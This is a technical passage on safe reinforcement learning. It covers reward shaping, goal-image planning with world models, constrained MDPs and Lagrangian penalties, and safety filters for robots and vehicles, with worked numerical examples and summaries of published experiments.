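If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. The second term depends only on the starting state, so every controller's return changes by the same amount and their ranking is unaffected. Suppose Φ is minus the distance in metres and γ is 0.99. A robot that stands still 10 metres from the goal gets 0.1 points of extra reward per step, which adds up to 10 over an endless run with discounting. A robot that drives to the goal and stays there also gets 10 in total, but it gets them sooner.

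The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor guide. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to adjust its potential throughout training. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an extra reward for individual moves preserves the optimal controllers in every possible world only if it has the potential-based form, apart from rescaling.

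A designer who penalises failure can therefore use nearness to guide learning without raising the threshold penalty. If the satellite earned 1 point for resting at height 10 and nearness were used only as a shaping potential, any positive penalty would still be enough. But shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward, so if crashing was optimal before shaping, it remains optimal afterwards.

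The cancellation fails when an episode ends, because the final potential γᴺΦ(s_N) remains and depends on where the machine stopped. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped reward is higher for the second state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

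The same problem can make crashing advantageous. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal and its potential is 10 minus its distance from the goal in metres. The robot gains 5 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing, with no discounting. If it stays where it is, the episode ends after a time limit.

| Outcome | Original return | Shaped, final potential kept | Shaped, final potential zero |
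|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash 1 metre from the goal | −5 | 4 | −5 |

Under the original reward, the robot should set off only if its chance of crashing is below 50%. If the final potential is left in place, setting off gives a higher reward than staying put even when the robot is certain to crash.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode. The last step of the crash then removes all the potential the robot has built up, which restores the original ranking. The rule covers every kind of ending, including a time limit, but a state's potential has to be zero only in runs that end there. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward for the last step to zero instead. That doesn't work, because a robot that crashes from 2 metres away in the example would keep 8 points of potential and finish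 with 3.

Some designers deliberately break the rule that the final potential must be zero. If only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, wherever it ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero final potentials because they can speed up learning, even though they may change the optimal controller. That is a reasonable tradeoff when a failed run only wastes time. When a run can end in a crash, the designer also has to check that the final potential is smaller than the failure penalty.

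### Planning towards a goal image

Some robots use goal distance directly to choose their actions. They rely on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Many recent world models turn each camera image into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, and predict how those numbers will change rather than predicting images.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, is a well-known example. Its developers first trained a network on a large collection of videos, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. To give the arm a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner imagines many action sequences, keeps the most promising, tries variations on them, and repeats. It carries out the first action of the best plan, looks again and replans. Its score for a plan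 is

‖predicted final representation − representation of the goal image‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Lower is better.

The score contains no term for collisions, damage or irreversible changes, and it depends only on the final moment. A plan that knocks over a glass on the way scores well if the last predicted image looks right. Failure can affect the score indirectly, because a broken glass in view would make the scene look less like the goal. But the size of that effect depends on how much the break changes the representation, not on how bad the damage is. The planner limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because the model predicts large movements less reliably.

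The arm reached a given position in all ten trials at each of two laboratories. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, it needed two intermediate images, one showing the object in the arm's grip and one showing the object near its destination. The main robot tests did not measure how well the arm avoids obstacles.

Successors have kept the same kind of objective. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains a new predictor on data from several kinds of robot and still scores plans by how close they come to the goal image's representation. LeWorldModel, a small model that learns directly from images, uses the squared distance instead. (A few systems add protection, such as *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a parking system with safety penalties and a run-time shield.)

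In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel's objective in TwoRoom, a simple world in which a wall with one doorway separates two rooms. Nothing there can break, but the wall blocks the direct path to a goal in the other room. The planner reached 1.7% of distant goals and typically stopped at the wall. More than tripling the number of plans it considered in each round raised the success rate to only 2.5%.

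Li and colleagues could read the agent's position from the model's representation almost perfectly, but the numbers that encode position accounted for only 0.5% to 0.7% of the distance that the planner minimised. When they scored plans by those numbers alone, success rose to 90.8%. A goal image may therefore fail to discourage damage even when the model represents the damage accurately, because the damage may contribute very little to the distance.

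Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured how the distance between representations changes with true distance in the same world. The representation distance rose over short distances, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. Of 37 failed attempts in one set of tests, 26 ended further from the goal than they began. At equal physical distance, positions on opposite sides of the wall were also 4% closer together in the representation than positions in the same room.

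Encoders differ on this last point. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) examined another version of LeWorldModel that placed positions across the wall 1.79 times as far apart, though the paper drew no conclusion about behaviour from that figure. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) compared several encoders and found that all of them placed much of the wrong room close to the goal.

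Even a good measure of straight-line distance can mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that a necessary detour often makes the score worse at first. If the plan ends before the score recovers, it ranks below a plan that makes no useful progress. Looking further ahead helps, but the planner then has many more plans to search, and prediction errors build up.

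A better score estimates how long the machine will take to reach the goal. Li and colleagues trained a small network on recordings to predict the number of steps between two states, and left the world model unchanged. In their main test, success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. Singh used a similar method and raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%. With the original LeWorldModel weights, however, the success rate was only 34% using Singh's learned estimate, compared with 70% using a simple distance between decoded positions. That model's predictions were less accurate, which made the learned estimate unreliable.

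### Irreversible mistakes

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards from which the agent can't recover, unlike a wall, which only delays it. An agent can fall through ice, a robot arm can break, and a block can drop into a pit. A typical attempt to cross a hazard fails half the time, and failure makes the goal permanently unreachable.

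In the simplest example, the direct path crosses ice and takes 10 steps, while a detour takes 20. A fallen agent may lie five steps from the goal, closer than an agent halfway round the detour, so a planner that minimises distance can rank the fall above the detour. The world model also makes the danger harder to detect, because it is trained to minimise average squared error and so predicts a blend of crossing and falling that matches neither outcome.

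Chowdhury and colleagues made two main changes. Their planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores each future by the estimated time to the goal. If the agent never arrives, the time is set to the full 50 steps of the episode. Crossing the ice then has an average time of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so the detour is better.

This score includes an implicit failure penalty. If the chance of falling is f, crossing the ice takes 10 + 40f steps on average, which is fewer than the detour takes whenever f is below 25%. With an episode of 1,000 steps, that limit drops to about 1%. The episode length therefore sets the acceptable risk, although a designer may have chosen that length for unrelated reasons. A broken arm also gets the same score as an arm that ran out of time, much as turning back counted the same as dying in the Everest model.

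The estimate of time has to be *asymmetric*, meaning that the time from A to B can differ from the time from B to A. Falling through the ice takes one step. If climbing back out also counted as one step, the hole could be at most one step farther from the goal than the edge of the ice is, and the objective would barely penalize a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to keep the estimated time from each recorded state to the next within one step and to push all other pairs of states apart. Because no recording shows an agent climbing out of the hole, the estimated time for that journey can keep growing. The network learns which changes are irreversible without labels, but the recordings have to include some falls.

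They tested the changes separately on four tasks that the planner solved at least 99.5% of the time when the hazard was switched off:

| Score | One predicted future | Eight sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal's representation | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Asymmetric time to the goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |

Giving the planner the possible falls helped little when it still scored outcomes by distance to the goal. Scoring by a symmetric time estimate worked no better than scoring by distance, with a success rate of 61.1% on the same eight futures. Allowing the plan to change after new observations raised the full system's success rate to 91.4%.

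The new method did worse than the original distance planner on a task where a robot has to push a block past a pit. It succeeded in 13.5% of tests, while the original planner, which pushed the block straight across, succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route goes around the pit and begins by moving the robot away from its goal position, and the new method did not plan far enough ahead to complete it. A block in the pit and an unfinished detour both count as failures, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that more blocks fell in.

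## Constraints on a separate cost signal

Under a constraint, the designer sets the highest acceptable failure rate, and the learning program has to find a controller that stays within it. If the designer instead sets the size of a failure penalty, the failure rate depends on how much the controller can gain by taking risks.

The constrained Markov decision process introduced earlier keeps cost separate from reward. The controller maximises its expected total reward r while keeping its expected total cost c at or below a limit d. Both totals are usually discounted. If entering a failure state has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and a failure ends the episode, then the expected total cost without discounting is the chance of failure. A cost can also measure fuel use or closeness to other vehicles, and a problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

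The factory manager from earlier has a reliable plan that costs 475 and fails 5% of the time, and a cheap plan that costs 90 and fails 10% of the time. If the manager limits the failure rate to 7%, the cheap plan is too risky and the reliable plan is safer than it needs to be. The best solution is to choose between them at random, using the cheap plan 40% of the time. The failure rate is then exactly 7%, and the average production cost is 321.

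An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal controller that never randomises, but a constrained one may not, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With a single limit, the best controller needs to randomise in at most one state, but even that can be hard to defend. If a car decides at random whether to brake, engineers will struggle to explain an accident afterwards. If random choice is banned, the best remaining controller may perform far worse, and even checking whether there is a non-random controller that satisfies the limits is NP-hard.

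### The Lagrangian method

Learning programs usually handle a constraint by turning it into a penalty whose size changes during training. The *Lagrangian method* maximises

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d),

where the weight λ is never negative. While λ stays fixed, this is an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc, so λ works exactly like a failure penalty. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and updates the weight:

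λ ← max{ 0, λ + η × (measured cost − d) }.

Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the controller exceeds the limit and falls when the controller is safer than necessary.

In the factory, suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 10,000. The program first chooses the cheap plan, which exceeds the limit by 3 percentage points, so λ rises by 300 per update. After 26 updates, λ passes 7,700, the penalty at which the two plans are equally good, and the program switches to the reliable plan. That plan is 2 percentage points below the limit, so λ falls by 200 per update until the program switches back.

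A constraint improves on a fixed penalty because its weight, λ, adapts when circumstances change. In an earlier example, a driver could choose any amount of caution x, with a crash probability of e^(−x), and a penalty of 1,000 led to one crash in 1,000 trips. If the burden of each unit of caution doubles, perhaps because the driver's time is worth more, the same penalty leads to two crashes in 1,000 trips. With a limit of one crash in 1,000 trips, λ rises to 2,000 and the crash rate stays at the limit. But if the designer sets a limit that no controller can meet, λ rises indefinitely.

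The factory example also shows a weakness of the method. The program keeps switching between the plans. It uses the cheap one about 40% of the time, but the controller may be either plan when training stops. Szepesvári argues that the weight should adapt faster than the controller, but nearly all the learning papers that use two speeds do the opposite. In a small simulation, the best controller had to choose an action that incurs a cost exactly half the time. The controller gradually settled at about half when the weight adapted faster, but kept swinging between always and never choosing that action when the weight adapted more slowly. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that adapting the weight faster works in general.

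### Why a fixed penalty cannot replace a risk limit

Using the final weight from a run of the Lagrangian method as a fixed penalty doesn't ensure that a controller will choose the 40% mixture. In the factory, that weight would be 7,700, and at this penalty both plans and every mixture of them have an expected total of 860. A controller that always uses the cheap plan, and fails 10% of the time, is therefore just as optimal as one that uses the 40% mixture. Changing the penalty slightly doesn't help, because it makes one of the two plans the only optimum.

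Massiani and colleagues give an even simpler example. A controller can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may not exceed 0.01. If the controller takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected discounted reward and its discounted risk of failure are both 0.1θ. The best controller within the limit therefore takes the risky action 10% of the time.

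Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which arrives one step later than the reward. The expected return becomes

0.1θ − 0.01θp = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and the controller always fails. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0. At exactly 10, every value of θ has a return of zero, so a controller that always fails scores the same as one that never does. The matching penalty would still be 10 if the limit were 0.05 and the right answer were to take the risk half the time. The penalty therefore carries no information about how much risk the designer will accept. (These sums treat the choice as happening once. If the controller chose again at every step, the best probability would be about 9%, but the matching penalty would still be 10.)

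Szepesvári calls the general mistake the "scalarization fallacy", and the argument against it runs as follows:

1. Suppose some fixed weight turned every constrained problem into an ordinary one with the same solutions.
2. Every ordinary problem has an optimal controller that never randomises.
3. That controller would then also be optimal for the constrained problem.
4. But in some constrained problems, every controller that never randomises is worse than the best one that does.

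Even the best possible weight can leave several controllers tied for first place, some of which break the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often on average, including always playing rock. But always playing rock is a bad strategy against an opponent who can react, and the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight in response to the controller.

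A fixed penalty can work when no controllers tie. The cautious driver has a single best level of caution at every penalty, so a penalty of 1,000 gives the same result as a limit of one in 1,000. The designer still has to work out the right penalty and recalculate it whenever the task changes.

A limit of exactly zero on the average chance of failure is different because no possible run may fail. The controller can't balance risky runs against safe ones and has to stay inside the viability kernel. This leaves an ordinary problem with fewer allowed actions, and any penalty above the threshold solves it. In the two-action example, every penalty above 10 gives the right answer. Where no controller can guarantee safety, Massiani and colleagues suggest using a risk limit instead, and expect that penalising failures would make the controller perform worse than it could.

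### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all runs. Suppose a fleet of cars has a limit of one crash per 100 trips, and 90% of its trips are on empty roads where nothing can go wrong. The cars can then crash on 10% of their city trips without breaking the limit, because the trips on empty roads lower the average without making the city trips any safer.

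The best action in one state can therefore depend on how often the machine starts in another. Szepesvári shows this with a two-state example, in which runs that start on the right provide a safety margin that lets runs starting on the left take more risk. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best controller takes the unsafe action in two-thirds of those runs. If 80% start there, it does so in a quarter of them.

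The average also doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. If a near miss costs 1 and a fatal crash costs 100, a car that has one near miss on every trip has the same average cost as a car that has a fatal crash on 1% of its trips and otherwise drives perfectly. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider this unacceptable in safety-critical systems and require the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

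Some methods instead limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst runs. For the worst 1% of trips, this average is 1 for the car with the near misses and 100 for the car with the fatal crashes. A limit of 10 would rule out the second car but still allow a fatal crash on one trip in 1,000.

### Whether one reward is enough

The failure of fixed weights is relevant to an older dispute about Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence. They acknowledged that a task can have several objectives, but argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

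Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that some good compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose the factory has a third plan that costs 350 and fails 7% of the time. For a manager with a 7% limit who refuses to choose at random, this is the best plan. But no failure penalty selects it. Below 7,700 the cheap plan has a lower total, above 7,700 the reliable plan does, and at 7,700 the third plan's total is 889 compared with 860 for the others. (A manager who is willing to choose at random doesn't need the third plan, because the 40% mixture is just as safe and costs 321.)

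Their other main argument is that a program that receives only the combined reward has to learn again when the weights change. If it receives each objective separately, it can learn about all of them at once and adapt almost immediately. This matters if people's priorities shift while a system is in use. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry.

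A designer can force a threshold into a single reward, but the method Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe in a forum post is awkward. A running total can reach the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer has to withhold all reward until the end of the episode, and the program gets no immediate feedback on its actions. In their work on preventing side effects, they found that tuning a single-reward program to behave safely took much more time and effort for some problems. They concede that methods with several rewards need more computation and are less developed.

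Skalse and Abate (2023) proved part of this argument in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They considered rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and showed that one such reward can rank all controllers in the same order as a rule that combines several only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't reproduce the ranking given by maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, except in trivial cases such as when every controller already meets the threshold.

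The theorem is about the whole ranking of controllers, which is a demanding standard. If the designer only wants a particular non-random controller to come first, some reward always achieves that. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because learning programs rarely find the best controller in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A designer may not need the exact ranking, though. Ranking an unsafe controller above a safe one can cause an accident, but ranking two safe controllers in the wrong order just wastes some money.

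Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend using penalties alone. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that the limits researchers usually set on cost are loose enough to allow frequent failures. They think it is simpler to improve the reward, which works with any standard value-based learning algorithm. Their Minmax penalty is meant to make failure as unlikely as possible, so it doesn't conflict with the results on non-zero limits. It applies only to failures that end the episode and is the same for all of them. They acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty for less serious failures.

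The two sides are partly solving different problems. A designer who wants as few failures as possible can use a penalty, but one who has to meet a specified failure rate needs a limit. Szepesvári takes a middle position, arguing that constrained problems are different but that progress on single-reward problems still helps, because the Lagrangian method solves a single-reward problem at every stage.

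### Experiments that compare the two

Much of the experimental work uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 with results for several learning methods. One of these, TRPO, limits how much the controller changes at each update but does not constrain cost. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty with an adjustable weight. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every update within the cost limit. In the standard navigation task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot enters a hazard, and the usual cost limit is 25. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards.

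Later papers describe the 2019 results differently. Massiani and colleagues write that penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO, while Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that CPO had a lower total cost than TRPO-Lagrangian. The first account probably refers to Lagrangian methods, which adjust their penalties to meet a limit, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence for fixed penalties.

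Thomas and colleagues compared their penalty method with four constraint-based methods on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended if the robot fell or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. Over five training runs per method, the penalty method earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer failures.

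The penalty method had an important advantage in the comparison because it learned a model of the robot's movements and practised on simulated steps, while the constraint methods learned only from real steps, where each mistake counted as a failure. A version of the same program without the penalty failed more often, so the penalty helped. But the experiment can't separate the advantage of a penalty over a constraint from the advantage of having a model.

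The constraint methods also had loose settings. Thomas and colleagues tuned the risk limit and the discount factor for risk on one of the four methods, then used the same values for the others. For the hopper, the limit was 0.3 and the discount factor was 0.6. If the limit applies to discounted risk, a fall that is certain to happen in three steps counts as 0.6³, or about 0.22, which is within the limit. The penalty method used a discount factor of 0.99, so a fall three steps away kept 97% of its weight. The best starting weight for the Lagrangian method ranged from 1 for the ant and humanoid to 1,000 for the hopper and cheetah.

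Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested two constraint methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, in their experiment with the robot that crosses a field of hazards. The task is a harder version of Safety Gym's PointGoal1 in which any collision ends the episode. They compared these methods with plain TRPO and with TRPO plus their learned penalty, over ten training runs each. Both constraint methods earned high rewards but, like plain TRPO, collided far more often than TRPO with the learned penalty.

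TRPO-Lagrangian is a closer comparison for the learned penalty, because both build on TRPO. Both also adjust their penalties during training, the learned penalty according to the range of estimated values and TRPO-Lagrangian according to the measured cost. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried the usual cost limit of 25, but if a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total can never exceed 1, so this limit has no effect. Their main results use a limit of zero, the best they found. With that limit, the Lagrangian weight can only rise, to a level that depends on its step size and the length of training.

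The result was different in the original PointGoal1 task, where collisions don't end the episode. With a limit of 25 for the constraint methods, the learned penalty still led to fewer violations, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The theory behind the penalty doesn't cover this case. The robot received the full penalty at every step in a hazard, so it could be penalized many times for a single crossing.

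In 2026, Oh and colleagues compared CPO with soft actor-critic as baselines in a study of safety filters. The tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and the robot was a simulated car. Soft actor-critic had no cost signal, only the implicit penalty of the episode ending at a violation. Each method had five training runs.

In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall, and CPO had more violations than soft actor-critic over 100,000 training steps. In the other, the car had to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a wall, and soft actor-critic had more violations than CPO over 150,000 steps. CPO also earned much less reward within these budgets, though it roughly caught up when the researchers trained it for longer. Unlike CPO, soft actor-critic learns repeatedly from stored experience, so a short budget puts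 CPO at a disadvantage whether or not constraints help.

The methods differ in too many ways for these experiments to show whether penalties or constraints are safer in general. The choice of limit alone can reverse a result. Tan and colleagues' drones rarely reached the goal with a low limit, and with a high one they usually reached it but flew through obstacles. A fairer test would train one algorithm with the Lagrangian method, then retrain it from scratch with the final weight as a fixed penalty, keeping the same rules for ending an episode and the same number of steps.

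## Safety filters outside the objective

Penalties and constraints affect what a controller learns, but neither can stop the finished controller from choosing a fatal action. A safety filter can, because it checks every action while the machine is running:

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts where the action leads and whether the machine could still avoid failure from there.
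3. If it could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the filter substitutes a fallback action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. As before, it can brake at 8 m/s² and can't steer around the pedestrian, so it needs 14.1 metres to stop. The controller keeps proposing to hold the car's speed. The filter checks each proposal by simulating 0.1 seconds at that speed followed by full braking. It allows the first three proposals, which bring the car to 15.5 metres from the pedestrian. A fourth would leave only 14 metres, so the filter brakes instead and the car stops 1.4 metres from the pedestrian.

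This filter requires only one manoeuvre that reliably ends in a safe state, here braking until the car is parked, and not the whole viability kernel. It allows an action only if braking would still work afterwards, so braking is always available at the next step.

### Barrier functions and fallback controllers

The filter in the example does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a filter should take over. If the machine has only a few possible actions, the filter can rule out the unsafe ones. If the machine can brake or steer by any amount, the filter can choose the safe action closest to the one proposed, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

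A *control barrier function* makes this correction gradual. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

h(s′) ≥ ρh(s),

where s′ is the next state and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give this version for machines that act in discrete steps. At each step, h can lose at most a fixed share of its value, so it never becomes negative.

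For the car, h can be the spare distance, which is the gap to the pedestrian minus the stopping distance. With a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 15 m/s, the spare distance is 5.9 metres. If ρ is 0.9, the car may use up a tenth of that, or 0.59 metres, in the next step. Holding its speed would use up 1.5 metres, so the filter immediately starts braking at about 4.8 m/s². If ρ is 0, the filter again brakes only at the last moment.

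The gap alone does not work as h, because it can be positive when the car is already in an unviable state. Finding a valid h is the main difficulty with this method. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), complicated machines require a separate analysis in each case.

Reachability analysis computes both parts of the filter from a description of failure and a model of the machine. The reachability value shows which states are viable, and the controller that maximises it serves as the fallback. A third type, the *model predictive safety filter*, searches at every step for a sequence of actions that leads to a known safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) notes that this usually takes less preparation than the other types but more computation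 while the machine is running.

### Whether a filter costs performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter doesn't have to limit how well a machine can do its task, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which blocks every action that could take the machine out of the viability kernel and leaves all other actions unchanged. They also assume that training starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the machine's responses to its actions change over time.

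Under these assumptions, the machine never fails during training, whatever the learning program proposes. A program that would find the optimal controller in an ordinary problem also finds the optimal controller for the problem with the filter. That controller gets as much reward as the best controller that never fails, as long as the filter stays in place.

The last result follows from the definition of a perfect filter. The filter ensures that the machine carries out a safe action whatever the controller proposes, and it leaves safe proposals unchanged, so every safe action is available. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. The two problems have the same recursive rule for the value function, and since that rule has only one solution, they have the same value function.

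The theorem's comparison excludes controllers that allow failure. With γ = 0.5, for example, a perfect filter stops the camera ship from dropping out of state 3, even though the ship would earn more reward by crashing. The theorem is also uninformative for a machine that always has some chance of failing, because such a machine's kernel is empty.

An overcautious filter does reduce performance. Suppose the designer of the car's filter doesn't trust the brakes and assumes they can slow the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 8. If the car can see only 20 metres ahead, the filter limits it to 12.6 m/s instead of 17.9, about 30% slower. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar effect for a learned filter. When the researchers removed one term from the filter's training objective, the filter still worked but became more restrictive, and the machine did its task less well.

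Oh and colleagues tested two filters on the simulated car from the previous section. Both used a fallback controller learned by trial and error. One filter used a learned estimate of the reachability value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely.

The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter with the learned estimate had some violations, but fewer than either CPO or soft actor-critic without a filter. Controllers trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as the others. In the task of driving fast around a circle, the simulating filter also sped up learning and led to the highest reward, probably because it prevented crashes that would otherwise interrupt the driving.

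These counts exclude the training of the fallback controller, which took 2 million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as either task took, and presumably involved many crashes. The result is therefore most relevant to engineers who can build the filter in a simulator before a real machine starts learning.

### What a filter has to know

A failure penalty requires only a way to detect failures, but a filter also requires advance knowledge of which states lead to them. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this knowledge usually comes from a model of the machine's behaviour, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor, such as a person.

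A filter keeps working when the task changes. Suppose pictures taken in state 4 of the spaceship world become worth 60 points instead of 6. The threshold penalty then rises from 8 to 116, so a designer who keeps a penalty of 20 gets a controller that crashes the ship. The filter still blocks the drop, because the new rewards don't change how the ship moves. Oh et al. point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the failure set and the machine's behaviour stay the same.

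A change in the machine's behaviour is more serious. If rain halves the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s. A filter still set for 8 m/s² starts braking at 15.5 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s. A controller trained on dry roads with a penalty could also brake too late, so this is not a reason to prefer a penalty.

A filter also needs an acceptable action to fall back on. The guarantee in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* assumes that one is always available, but a car hemmed in by traffic may have none, and the filter can then only choose the least dangerous action.

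Penalty size matters again in some learned filters. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter with a fixed penalty for each violation, together with terms that discourage unnecessary corrections. If the penalty is too small relative to the other terms, the filter can learn to let failures through. The paper also adds rewards to stop the program from ending episodes early to escape later penalties, the same incentive that may have made Hao's robot arm crash.

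### Filters learned from images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to describe with distances and equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot that spills sweets while picking up an open bag. If the robot pulls up the wrong end of the bag too quickly, a spill can become unavoidable before any sweets fall out.

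The filter uses a world model to predict the results of actions from camera images. A second network learns from labelled images to recognise failures. The reachability value is then estimated by training inside the world model, which requires no further spills on a real table. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action, and the fallback takes over if the estimated value of the next state falls below a small positive threshold.

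Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simple simulated vehicle for which they could compute the correct answer. The fallback avoided a collision in 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible. A version that received the vehicle's exact position and direction instead of images succeeded in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Its controller had trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but the arm still knocked one over in 36% of 50 trials. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other trials. An alternative filter, which limited the estimated risk of failure, was very sensitive to its limit. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of trials in which the arm toppled a block from 28% to 22%, but raised the share in which it left the task unfinished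 from 4% to 70%.

For the sweets, the researchers used 1,300 recordings of a real arm, including 150 in which a person deliberately spilled Skittles. They tested the filter on a controller that had learned a bad way to lift the bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter barely affected a controller that already lifted the bag well.

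The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised them as similar bags but predicted their movement incorrectly. Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. When the training data for the simulated vehicle's world model contained no right turns, the filter classified failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

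*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user define a new failure at run time by supplying an image of it. The filter treats any state with a similar enough representation as a failure. The method may have the same weakness as planning towards a goal image, because the similarity can depend mostly on details unrelated to the damage.

### Controllers trained behind a filter

A controller that has trained only behind a filter may never learn to avoid failure itself. The argument has four steps:

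1. Training changes a controller's behaviour only through differences in reward.
2. When a filter replaces an unsafe proposal, the controller gets the reward for the replacement.
3. The unsafe proposal therefore earns as much as the safe action, and training gives the controller no reason to prefer the safe one.
4. If someone removes the filter, the machine carries out the unsafe proposals.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect behind the second and third steps *action aliasing*. Near the pedestrian, a car that proposes to accelerate gently and one that proposes to accelerate hard both end up braking. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the learning program can't distinguish the worse one from the better one.

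The largest test of the conclusion is *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which ran 880 experiments with several kinds of filter and training. It found that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter. In one set of experiments, a simulated spacecraft had to dock slowly with another. Controllers trained with a filter succeeded in 92% of tests when the filter was kept and 34% when it was removed. But controllers trained with a filter to balance a pendulum succeeded every time, with or without it.

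The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of this. The pendulum controller earns the most reward when the pendulum is upright, which is also the safest position, so it learns safe behaviour from the task itself. The spacecraft controller earns reward for getting closer, and the filter imposes the speed limit. Chance also affected the outcome, because some training runs in the same experiment produced dependent controllers and others didn't.

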